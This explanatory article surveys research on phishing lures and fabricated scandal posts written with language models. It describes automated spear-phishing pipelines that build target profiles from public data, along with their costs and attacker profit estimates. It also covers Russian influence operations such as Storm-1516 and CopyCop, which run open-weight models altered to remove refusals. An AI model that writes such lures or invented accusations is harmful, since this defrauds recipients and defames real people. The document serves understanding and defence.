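# Phishing lures and fabricated scandal posts written by language models

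## What are phishing lures and fabricated scandal posts?

A phishing lure is the text of a message meant to trick someone into clicking a link, giving up a password or sending money. A fabricated scandal post is a post or article that accuses a person or organisation of wrongdoing the author made up. People wrote both long before computers could, but language models now produce either in seconds. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text, and they write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

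A phishing lure is the wording used in a phishing deception. It doesn't include the link, the fake website behind the link or the system that sends the message. In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many people, while in spear phishing the attacker writes for one person and uses facts about them. Fabricated scandal posts are a form of disinformation, which is content that someone spreads knowing it is false. Many documented examples come from influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to sway opinion, often through fake accounts or fake news sites.

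Both kinds of text need an invented story, some reason to believe it, and an act the writer wants from the reader. In a lure the act is usually a click or a payment, and in a scandal post it is a share. A reader who acts on a lure loses their own password or money. A scandal post harms the person accused and usually not the reader who shares it, so that reader has less reason to check the story first.

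### The parts of a lure

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 56 studies of phishing text written by language models, divides a lure into four elements. The pretext is an invented situation, such as a problem with an account, that gives the recipient a reason to treat the message as real. The requested action is what the sender wants the recipient to do. The persuasive cue pressures the recipient to comply, for instance with a short deadline or a claim of authority. The means of acting is a link, a phone number, an attachment or a payment address.

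The largest recent count of these elements is in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), by Park, Lee and colleagues. They used a language model to sort 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, collected between June 2025 and June 2026. On a sample of 1,000 emails, the model agreed almost entirely with two security researchers. The collection covers phishing emails in general, not only those written by language models.

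The emails used a wide variety of pretexts. Promotions were the most common, at 21.3%, ahead of invoices, account problems, romance and rewards. The requested actions varied much less. Senders asked recipients to visit a link in 73.0% of the emails, and to make a phone call or start a chat in 13.6%. About two thirds of the emails impersonated a company or a government body.

The action that senders request depends heavily on their pretext. Senders of fake invoices mostly wanted a call or chat, typically to cancel a charge. Extortionists mostly wanted cryptocurrency, and senders who posed as colleagues mostly wanted a reply. These pairings also change over time. Park and colleagues compared their emails with an older collection and found that calls and chats had grown from 6.7% of the actions requested in invoice lures in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025.

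Some of the elements may be outside the message or missing. Attackers often put the pretext in an attached PDF and keep the email short. In 5.3% of the emails, there was too little content to show any pretext, and many of these contained only a generic instruction to visit a website.

### The parts of a scandal post

A scandal post has four comparable parts: an accusation, supposed evidence, a supposed source and an invitation to share. A French case from February 2026 had all four. It falsely tied President Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to eNCA's *France detects Russia-linked Epstein smear attempt against Macron* (2026), which carried a report by the news agency AFP. The accusation appeared days after the US Justice Department released nearly three million documents from the Epstein investigation, when a new name would have surprised few readers.

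The operators backed the story with screenshots of altered documents, including an email exchange that does not exist in the released files, and a video with AI-dubbed audio. They cloned the website of France-Soir and stole the name of a reporter at a different newspaper, Le Parisien. To make the byline credible, they had already published 91 fake articles under the reporter's name, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, an article in The Economist. Several accounts with a record of spreading pro-Russian disinformation then posted the story at the same time. It passed a million views before the site closed later that day.

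French officials attribute the case to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. SGDSN, the French secretariat for defence and national security, published an analysis of 77 operations that Storm-1516 ran between August 2023 and March 2025. The most common accusation, made in fourteen of them, was that Ukraine's president and his circle had diverted Western aid, often to buy luxury property. The operators again started from something real, a 2021 leak of offshore financial records that mentioned the president.

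The supposed sources can be elaborate. In August 2023 the operators presented an invented journalist who accused the president's mother-in-law of buying a villa in an Egyptian resort. That December they presented the journalist's supposed brother, who accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering the journalist for the story. Cloning news outlets remains a standard method. In DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), Nika Aleksejeva describes accounts that spread four falsehoods in August 2026 using copied websites and logos of reputable outlets.

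A story gains credibility as it moves from one outlet to another. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, call this narrative laundering and divide it into three stages. Placement is the first posting of the false story. Layering moves it to sources that look more credible. Integration is when genuine outlets and users endorse it and spread it widely. Their example is an October 2023 story that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1.1 million at a New York jeweller. It began as a video by a supposed former shop intern, who was actually a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg. A Nigerian news site ran the story among its sponsored content, and dozens of Russian outlets then cited that site as the original source.

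The invitation to share can be indirect. In the jeweller case, an anonymous account posted the story nearly a dozen times in one day in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of the influencers shared it the next day, and that post received nearly 750,000 views.

Lures and scandal posts can also overlap. According to SGDSN, operators linked to Storm-1516 copied the website of Macron's coalition before France's 2024 parliamentary election. On the copy, they offered voters 100 euros for their vote and asked for their social security numbers. The page looked like phishing, but the aim was presumably to make an accusation of vote-buying seem true, since the numbers would have gone to the party's real email address.

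### How a language model writes and refuses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. In a first phase called pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in an enormous body of text. The model learns the conventions of many kinds of writing this way, including how a company words a notice and how a newspaper attributes a claim, but the procedure doesn't test whether a sentence is true.

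After pre-training, a language model continues text but does not reliably carry out requests. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good answers. They also have people or other models judge its answers, then adjust it to make the preferred ones more likely. They train it to refuse harmful requests in the same way, by including such requests in training and rewarding answers that decline them.

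Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and it can fail. Phishing requests are hard to recognize because an honest notice about an overdue invoice and a fraudulent one may have identical wording, since the fraud lies in who sends it and whether the invoice exists. The model has only the conversation as evidence, so it has to guess whether a request is honest. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can add filters and watch for abusive accounts. Those safeguards are lost with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the provider seeing how it is used.

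Before language models, a deceiver who wanted clean prose in a foreign language had to know the language or pay someone who did, and tailoring a message to one recipient took research and drafting time. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) treats tailoring as a trade-off between its cost and its expected return. In arithmetic terms, tailoring is profitable when the added chance of success, multiplied by the expected takings, exceeds the cost of the extra work. Models push that cost towards zero, so even a small added chance is enough. Similarly, Linvill and Warren (2023) found that the disinformation campaign they studied was faster, larger and cheaper than its Soviet predecessors, though they credited social media and online publishing as well as AI.

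Making messages easier to write does not necessarily make them more successful. Francia and colleagues point to research in which people fell for both crude and polished messages, and found that a wrong or vague personal detail can reveal that a message is fraudulent.

### What researchers measure

Studies of this text use at least eight outcome measures.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
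|---|---|---|
| Click rate | The share of delivered messages whose link the recipient clicked | Whether the recipient then gave anything away |
| Passwords entered | How often recipients typed login details into the fake page | The effect of lures that ask for a call or a payment |
| Messages reported | How often recipients alerted their organisation | Whether they clicked first |
| Rated credibility | The score readers give a message or post | What they would do about it |
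| Stated intention | The action readers say they would take | What they do in a real inbox |
| Belief | How far readers accept the claim | Whether they act on it |
| Sharing | How often readers pass a post on, or say they would | Whether they believe it |
| Recognition | How often readers tell deceptive text from honest text | Whether they notice when nobody has asked them to look |

Organisations mostly watch the click rate, but Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations (harmless imitation attacks on a client's own staff), argues that they should not rely on it alone. Its 2026 analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, argues that a falling click rate may only mean that employees have learned to spot the same few templates. The company wants clients to count entered passwords and reports as well. On their first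 simulation, more users reported the message than clicked, but 1.57% handed over their login details.

The headline figure of 2.47 million simulations somewhat overstates the evidence, because the findings rest on only 648 of the 1,288 organisations tested, those with a full year of records. The comparison over time uses 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of the total. Clicks and password leaks peaked at the six-month stage, when about half of the tests were hard. Between then and the twelve-month stage, clicks fell by 27%, leaks by 41% and reports by 19%, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*.

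Those three figures support the company's main argument. Leaks fell faster than clicks, so the number of leaks per click dropped by about a fifth, which a click rate would not show. The figures give less support to its claim that users grew more vigilant. Pistachio stresses that by the twelve-month stage users reported messages nearly twice as often as they clicked. But reporting had fallen since its six-month peak, and the ratio improved over that period only because clicks fell more. The groups of users at each stage also overlap but are not identical, and users at twelve months received a fifth fewer simulations than those at six. These differences may account for some of the apparent progress.

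The relation between clicks and reports depends heavily on the setting. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them and reported 5.62%, the reverse of Pistachio's result, where reports outnumbered clicks. Because the same person could do both, the researchers counted a report without a click as a separate outcome. Reporting was more of a habit than clicking. Staff who had reported one message reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Staff who had clicked on one clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else.

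"Click rate" can refer to different measures. Hydari and colleagues divide clicks by the number of messages, whereas some of Pistachio's figures give the share of users who clicked at least once in a year. These figures can differ widely. For example, someone who has a 3% chance of clicking on any one message and receives twelve in a year has about a 31% chance of clicking at least once, if the clicks are independent. Click rates also don't cover emails that ask only for something other than a visit to a link, which made up 18.2% of the real phishing emails counted by Park and colleagues.

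Surveys measure what people say they would do. Francia and colleagues told 180 working adults that they would see simulated phishing, then had them rate how convincing each message was from 0 to 100 and choose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The researchers call the first choice click intention and do not treat it as clicking. The design avoided subjecting people in real workplaces to a highly personal deception, but it meant that participants were already on their guard.

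The gap between measures is at least as wide for scandal posts. People share stories they doubt, sometimes to mock them, and believe stories they never share. Counts of views and shares also include the operators' own accounts, and the French authorities think some of the accounts that spread the Macron story were paid. Readers who distrust everything would score well on a recognition test that contains only deceptive messages, so researchers have to include honest ones and count the false alarms. They also have to decide whether readers should recognise machine-written text or false text, because these are different skills and language models now write plenty of honest email too.

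## How does a language model produce a phishing lure?

Software wrote spear phishing messages before today's language models existed. In 2018 John Seymour and Philip Tully described SNAP_R, a system that wrote phishing tweets for individual users six times faster than a person and drew a similar click rate in a small test. But it could write only simple tweets, and building it took considerable expertise. *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) recounts that case and shows how much easier the job had become.

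Hazell, who had no formal background in cybersecurity, collected the Wikipedia page of every member of the UK Parliament elected in 2019. He had a model condense each page into a short biography, then write a phishing message based on it. This produced messages for more than 600 members, and the key steps took a few hours. Each message cost less than a cent with one model and a few cents with a stronger one. Hazell sent none of them, so the study doesn't show whether they would have worked.

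For one member, Hazell also compared three generations of models, all now long out of date. The oldest model's letter could have gone to anyone, and the next model's was still vague. The newest model's letter mentioned the member's earlier career and trade-union family.

Politicians are easy to write tailored lures for because biographies of them already exist. An attacker first has to gather information about ordinary people. Hazell argues that attackers once had to concentrate on a few rich or powerful targets, but that cheaper tailoring puts ordinary people within reach too.

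In the studies surveyed by Chen and colleagues, early researchers asked a model for a message in a single, direct request. Later researchers automated more of the work by linking several steps into a pipeline, where each step's output becomes the next step's input and a person only has to start the process.

### From an email address to a message

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested such a pipeline on the staff of a German university. It started with nothing but email addresses. The researchers found public information linked to 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees, or 52%. The pipeline had nothing to work with for the rest. It has three stages:

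Email address → public web pages → profile → message

In the collection stage, software searches the public web for each address and saves the text of the pages it finds. The researchers left out sites that require a login, which would have given richer information but cost more and made it more likely that someone would notice.

In the profiling stage, a language model extracts from each page only what concerns the target, since a staff page may list dozens of people along with menus and legal notices. Another model then merges the extracts into a short profile that includes the person's name, institution and interests.

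In the writing stage, one model picks a suitable sender from a set of invented people, and a second model writes a message that fits both the sender and the recipient, so the pretext depends on the recipient's profile. At this university, the models mostly produced conference invitations, requests to collaborate, seminar announcements and administrative messages. The researchers expect the topics to differ at a company or a government office.

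Before sending the emails, the researchers read each one and removed four with inappropriate content, which they suspect the models had made up.

The researchers ran all the models in the pipeline on their own hardware, because they assumed an attacker would want to avoid being seen by a provider and because the university's privacy rules also favored local models. The models were small and open-weight, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models, though the researchers give no figures. The models also date from around the start of 2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

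### How accurate is the research on targets?

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that instead used an agent, a model that chooses its own next step. The agent searched and read until it had enough material, usually after two to five sources. The system then wrote a profile and a message, sent the message and recorded whether the recipient clicked. It ran on commercial models from 2024, and the researchers tested it on 101 volunteers, mostly from universities.

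The researchers graded the agent's profiles themselves. The agent found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases. In another 8% it identified the right person but found little useful information, and in 4% it described someone else. The study included 51 model-written emails, so 4% is only about two people.

When the volunteers signed up, they stated their affiliation and field. The researchers gave both to the agent and say this made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. The 88% therefore doesn't show how well the agent would do with only a name or an address. Czybik and colleagues started from addresses alone, but they give no error rate for their profiles.

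The published version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), compares the 88% for research accuracy with a 25% that, according to its own table, is the share of emails from 2023 whose text needed no changes. The comparison appears to show rapid progress, but the table has no figure for research accuracy in 2023.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in cybersecurity, reports that a system by Kim and colleagues collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. The accuracy of contact details is a narrower measure than the quality of a profile. It is easier to verify, but contact details give the writer less material for a lure.

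### What does a message cost?

Czybik and colleagues report that producing messages for all 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, or about 45 seconds per message. They assume a rental price of $2 an hour, which makes about $100, and they spent another $20 on web searches, for a total of about 3 cents per message. They also give a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who received the model's spear phishing, or about 4.5 cents each, but don't explain the difference.

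Writing the messages took 11 of the 50 hours. Reading web pages and building profiles took almost 30, and choosing senders took nearly 10. Research is also most of the work for people. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 messages by hand, with five minutes of research and two of writing for each.

By that standard the pipeline was about nine times as fast. However, the researchers set the seven-minute limit, and it isn't the time a careful attacker would take. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on four targets while trying to match the amount of information their agent usually found. They needed about 34 minutes per target, including 23 for research.

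The table shows the cost of this human time at the two hourly wages in Heiding and colleagues' economic analysis, a global average of $2.25 and a US average of $34.55.

| Method | Time per message | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, Czybik and colleagues | 45 seconds of computing | $0.03 |
| Human expert, Czybik and colleagues | 7 minutes | $0.26 to $4 |
| Pipeline, Heiding and colleagues | No human time | About $0.04 |
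| By hand, Heiding and colleagues | 34 minutes | $1.30 to $19 |

The pipeline costs exclude development. Heiding and colleagues put the time spent building their own system at 260 hours, or $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. If the pipeline used by Czybik and colleagues had cost as much to build and served only one campaign of 4,010 messages, development would have added about $4 to the cost of each message. That would cancel the saving over paying an expert US wages to spend seven minutes on each message. Most of the cost advantage therefore comes from reusing the system on new targets.

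### Would it pay?

Heiding and colleagues also estimated an attacker's profit. In their model, the expected income from one message is p × q × m, where p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click yields money, and m is the amount taken. They then subtract the cost of the message and the wage the attacker could have earned elsewhere.

They set m at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q, so they used low, medium and high conversion rates from legitimate marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%).

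A message brings in about $1.72 at the medium value and the 54% click rate in the researchers' experiment. It costs 5 cents, with 4 for the models and 1 for the internet domains used to send it. The researchers allow one minute of an attacker's time per message, so an hour's work brings in about $100, or $98 after subtracting the global average wage. A human expert has the same click rate in their data but needs 30 minutes per message, so earns $1.20 an hour above that wage.

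This gap is probably too large. In the experiment, the experts wrote one email about a research project that could interest people in many fields, and sent it to all 24 people in their group. Spreading the half hour over 24 recipients would raise the expert's profit to about $80 an hour. The researchers argue that one email would not suit a larger, more varied audience. That is reasonable, but an expert who wrote to such an audience might not get a 54% click rate either.

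Heiding and colleagues conclude that automation can raise profits up to 50-fold in large campaigns. After paying for development, an attacker at the global average wage would break even at 2,832 targets with the high value of q, 9,878 with the medium value and 45,860 with the low value.

These thresholds also depend heavily on the click rate. If it were 10%, as Czybik and colleagues found for their pipeline, the medium threshold would rise to about 69,000 targets. With the low value of q, the attacker would lose a little money on every message and never break even. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which makes their profit estimates too high.

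The analysis shows that a cheap message isn't necessarily profitable. The largest uncertainty is what happens after the recipient clicks, and a better language model doesn't remove it.

### Where does generation go wrong?

In the study by Czybik and colleagues, more information about a person did not lead to better messages. People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. To look for a reason in the text, the researchers divided the profiles into three groups by length and measured how much of the wording remained after each step.

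The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the web extracts with the profiles the model wrote from them. This measure is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. At the 60th percentile, it was 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. The model mostly reused the words in the extracts when it had little material, but rephrased when it had more. Rephrasing can lose details or introduce speculation.

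The differences by profile length were smaller in the step from profile to message. The median message reused 18% of the words in a short or medium profile and 17% of those in a long one. The researchers also compared the 15 most frequent words in each profile with those in its message, leaving out common words such as "the". At most two words matched for 70% of long profiles, 65% of short ones and 62% of medium ones.

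Czybik and colleagues conclude that rich profiles lead to messages that keep fewer concrete details and match the person's interests less closely. The evidence for this is only suggestive. A message that keeps 17% of a long profile may contain more facts about the person than one that keeps 18% of a short profile. Counting words also doesn't distinguish a specific detail, such as a project's name, from a word that would fit anyone. People with a long public record may also be more careful with email for other reasons.

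In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models, all from 2024 or earlier, write 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They sent none of the emails to those people. They counted the named details, such as people, organisations and places, in both the posts and the emails. A person's posts contained about eight or nine. The emails contained between 17 and 50, but only one or two came from the posts, and the models made up most of the others.

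This was partly by design, because the researchers had each email built around a single element of the person's life. But it shows that a message can look highly personal while containing very little about its recipient. Invented details can also reveal the fraud.

The invented senders were often unconvincing too. Other language models rated the sender credible in 88% of the emails from the best model but only 57% of those from the worst. Their ratings closely matched those of human annotators on a sample. The worst model was an open-weight model that often signed with a generic pseudonym. When it gave the sender a specific job at an institution, its emails scored well on every measure.

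Models also sometimes combine people with similar names into one profile. Czybik and colleagues found this in the profiles they generated, though they describe it as a minor problem. A blended profile can be harder to spot than one about the wrong person, because most of it is true. Unless the attacker checks the profile, its errors would probably end up in the message.

### Does automation make lures work better?

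Few studies show how a language model produces a phishing lure. Chen and colleagues found that researchers mostly check whether a model's output looks like plausible phishing, and less often measure whether people click, reveal information or pay. Automated pipelines can produce many messages, but studies rarely compare them with a single request to the same model or with a person guiding the model. Chen and colleagues also found no good evidence on whether invented details about a target work as well as real ones. If they do, attackers could skip researching the target, which uses the most resources of any step in the pipeline.

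Czybik and colleagues measured clicks and compared their pipeline with generic phishing and with spear phishing by a human expert. This comparison tests the value of personal details but not whether the separate stages help, because no group received messages that a model wrote in one step from the same web pages.

Heiding and colleagues came closer to a direct test of full automation. For one group of recipients, people could correct the agent's research and edit its emails before they went out. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by no more than a few words, and corrected the research for 8%. The click rate was 56%, compared with 54% without human help. The researchers conclude that human help is already becoming redundant, but with about 25 recipients in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

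### Translation and conversation

The pipelines above write a single message. Many scams depend on an exchange that lasts days or weeks, so a model's replies also have to stay consistent with what each side has said and with its invented identity. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) describes 18,648 simulated conversations, in more than one language, between one model playing a scammer and another playing a victim. These simulations show how easily models can produce such exchanges, but not how people would respond.

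*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with someone before steering them towards a fake investment. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one a language model, believing both were human. The researchers had to add a memory of earlier days, realistic delays and a way to restart a conversation, because a model alone replies at once and never sends the first message.

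On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). The comparison is imperfect because the partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training and far less experience than real scammers.

The same researchers interviewed people who had worked inside scam compounds, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat history, which let them write to victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. None described a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than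 paying for a model.

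## How are fabricated scandal posts and fake exposés produced?

In the phishing pipelines above, a language model writes the deceptive message itself, but in influence operations people usually choose the false story and stage the evidence for it. The model rewrites and translates real news to fill the site where the story will appear, so readers find the accusation among hundreds of ordinary articles.

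The best-documented example is Storm-1516, the operation that French officials blame for the false Macron story. It publishes many of its stories on CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that also carries material for other Russian operations. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation and wrote the SGDSN analysis, links the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan has acknowledged owning some of the sites but denied that they belonged to a Russian operation, according to Recorded Future (2024), a company that studies online threats. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025.

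### What people supply

Staging a scandal takes performers, documents and accounts. In more than half of the 77 operations that SGDSN analysed, the operators had probably recruited people to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or appear in a staged scene. They matched performers to stories, so an Arabic speaker narrated a video that accused Ukraine of recruiting Islamic State fighters, and a Spanish speaker narrated one about the Ukrainian president supposedly buying cocaine in Argentina. Performers mostly read from a script, and many of those speaking French or English had strong Eastern European accents.

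The operators also forged documents, including an invoice for a 4.5-million-euro Bugatti that the president's wife had supposedly bought on a visit to France. In 45 of the operations, they first posted the story from a throwaway account. Three YouTube accounts they used in September 2023 had all been created on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them from one supplier. Other accounts took more preparation. For a story about toxic waste in Ukraine, the operators invented a French environmental journalist and posted about ecology under that name for twelve days before publishing the accusation.

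The operators have used AI-generated voices and faces in some of their staging since at least February 2024, and Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The operators may therefore come to need fewer performers, but they still need accounts with an audience, and they pay some of the account holders.

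### DCWeekly before and after AI

The clearest evidence of what a language model adds comes from DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and whose journalists were all fictional. It published more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. In one, President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts for $75 million. Tens of thousands of people repeated the yacht story on social media, including members of the US Congress.

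In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. They analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November of that year, about 94 a day. Even twenty invented stories would have made up less than 0.1% of that output. The other articles made the site look like a working newspaper.

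Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word from a few other sites and replaced the source's name with their own. From that day, searches for sentences from the articles found no match, but the facts, quotations and pictures still came from articles that other outlets had published the same day. One DCWeekly article carried a notice that it was generated by OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now long out of date but could already rewrite a news report.

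Other leftover notes describe the slant the operators asked for, which was cynical about NATO and US support for Ukraine and favourable to Republicans. The operators also had a model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help them choose which to use.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Copying | Rewriting with a model |
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit, RT | Fox News, Russian state media |
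| Daily output | Baseline | 2.4 times the baseline |
| Topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The last four rows compare June with October. They show how confident a separate model was, on average, that an article belonged to the category.

Topic entropy measures how evenly an article is spread over different topics. The formula is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that a statistical model assigns to topic i, out of 28 topics. An article about a single topic has an entropy of 0. Wack and colleagues averaged the entropy of individual articles, so the increase shows that individual articles mixed more topics. They interpret it as a sign that the site covered a wider range, but a site with one article on each of the 28 topics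 would have an average of 0. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range, because the earlier sources covered fewer subjects.

### What else changed at DCWeekly?

In this before-and-after comparison, a slow trend such as declining interest in the war would not produce a sudden jump on the day of the switch. Another change at about the same time could, and the researchers had no similar site without AI for comparison.

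The site had published much less in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the jump, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which put more violence in the news, but the increase in articles about guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not rule out changes inside the operation, such as more staff or money.

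The change of sources is harder to separate from the change of method. Rewriting an article takes more work than copying it, but a model probably raised output by letting the operators use more sources. The Gateway Pundit and RT already had the slant the operators wanted, but they published a limited number of articles. With a model, the operators could give a Fox News report the same slant and translate reports from Russian state media. If that is why output rose, the new sources were part of AI's effect. However, the operators could also have copied Fox News without a model, and the data don't show how much that alone would have increased output.

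To check whether the increase in output had made the articles worse, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 US adults. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, so that the change in topics would not affect the comparison. Participants read articles from one period, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the main point and how credible they found the website.

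Articles from both periods increased participants' agreement. The copied ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible in both periods. A large loss of persuasiveness is therefore unlikely, though there may have been a smaller one. The comparison was fairly demanding because experienced partisan writers wrote the copied articles. But the survey almost certainly tested the backdrop articles rather than the invented scandals, which were too rare to appear often in a random selection.

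### How CopyCop uses its own models

After the BBC's report, the operators quickly built similar sites that posed as news outlets in other US cities. By September 2025 they had set up more than 300 sites that year, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). They had also added content in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which shows how easily they can use a model to publish in a new language.

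The sites still publish what DCWeekly did: targeted stories, which people probably prepare, and large amounts of rewritten news. Of 35 sites aimed at US readers, the operators had promoted only six on social media or used them for their own invented stories. The other 29 carried rewritten news and were available for later use. In June 2024, Recorded Future had found that almost nobody was sharing the network's new AI-written articles on social media. Even with few readers, the articles could still be useful to the operators by giving each site a history before a scandal appeared on it.

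The work is not strictly divided between people and models. In June 2025, two CopyCop sites published an "exclusive" about leaked NATO intelligence reports of a huge planned Russian attack. One copy ended with a model's note about how it had rewritten the text, which shows that a model had at least reworded the story someone supplied.

CopyCop's operators no longer depend on companies such as OpenAI. Recorded Future concludes that they very likely run versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, that other developers altered to remove refusals. The company bases this partly on a training cutoff date in a model's output, which is weak evidence because such dates are often wrong. Dougan's own statements at a Moscow conference in January 2025 are stronger evidence. He complained about the Western bias of existing models, mentioned an uncensored Llama model and described asking the Russian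 news agency TASS for articles to train on. The US Treasury and The Washington Post have reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the servers.

The altered models may be less reliable than commercial ones. Some CopyCop sites published a model's note that the input text was unclear, and Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals makes a model worse at following instructions. However, DCWeekly published similar notes when it used OpenAI's model, so the more basic cause is that nobody reads the articles before they are published.

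These mistakes have revealed how the operators instruct their models. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites and found traces of instructions in 238 articles (9%) on 50 of the sites. Some of the traces are doubtful, because the count includes stray English phrases, and one example, an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from a website template.

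The most revealing trace is a checklist in which a model reported how it had followed ten instructions. The operators had told it to rewrite an existing article in French, remove references to other media, criticise the French and Ukrainian leadership, present Vladimir Putin favourably and avoid adding people whom the original had not mentioned. The slant could be far-fetched, as in an article that blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

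The researchers found the checklist in only one article, so they looked for its effects in the rest. They compared the CopyCop articles with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. Quotations appeared in 11% of sentences in the CopyCop articles and 32% in the newspapers, which fits the instruction to remove other media. About 10% of CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the newspapers. These differences are to be expected if the checklist was widely used, though other instructions could also have produced them.

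To identify the models, Icard and colleagues had seven candidates rewrite the articles. This method assumes that a model makes fewer changes to model-written text than to human-written text. The results support the claim that the operators used Llama 3 and suggest that they also used models from the French company Mistral.

### Invented scandals in the elections of 2025 and 2026

The operators often prepare sites before they need them. Between November 2024 and early January 2025, they registered more than a hundred web addresses for Germany's February election, according to SGDSN. The first three stories on these sites targeted Robert Habeck, the Green candidate, and included a false accusation of sexual assault. Later stories targeted Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate.

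Before Moldova's election in September 2025, the operators of a fake site accused President Maia Sandu of embezzling US aid for energy projects. The aid was real, but they invented the quote supporting the accusation and stole a Romanian journalist's name for the byline.

In Hungary, which voted in April 2026, Storm-1516 spread a story that opposition leader Péter Magyar had insulted Donald Trump. The story travelled widely on X, according to Euronews (2026), but Russian campaigns overall had limited reach compared with domestic disinformation, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026). Murray, Linvill and Warren found in *Hungary for more?* (2026) that Storm-1516 had added a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa, whose owners were probably paid to post the stories.

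At least seven of those accounts then appeared in campaigns against Armenia, which voted in June. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) covers 45 of these campaigns, most of them aimed at Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. The stories included claims of secret territorial concessions, a ban on statues of Jesus and an affair by Pashinyan's wife. Posts in a sample of 15 campaigns had 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, such as likes and shares, about one for every 850 views. The most viewed story was about territory, and the one about the affair drew the most interactions.

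About 91% of the posts were in English, so DFRLab concludes that the operators mainly wanted to influence opinion abroad. But they also ran at least 18 sites in Armenian, which suggests some interest in local readers. One day in May, 15 of these sites published the same picture within 45 minutes, with the same accusation against Pashinyan. The supposedly independent outlets probably got their articles from one source.

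Articles on three other sites were in fluent Armenian but contained Russian words, some with correct Armenian endings. A person writing in Armenian would be unlikely to make that mistake, so DFRLab suspects the articles were automatically translated from Russian.

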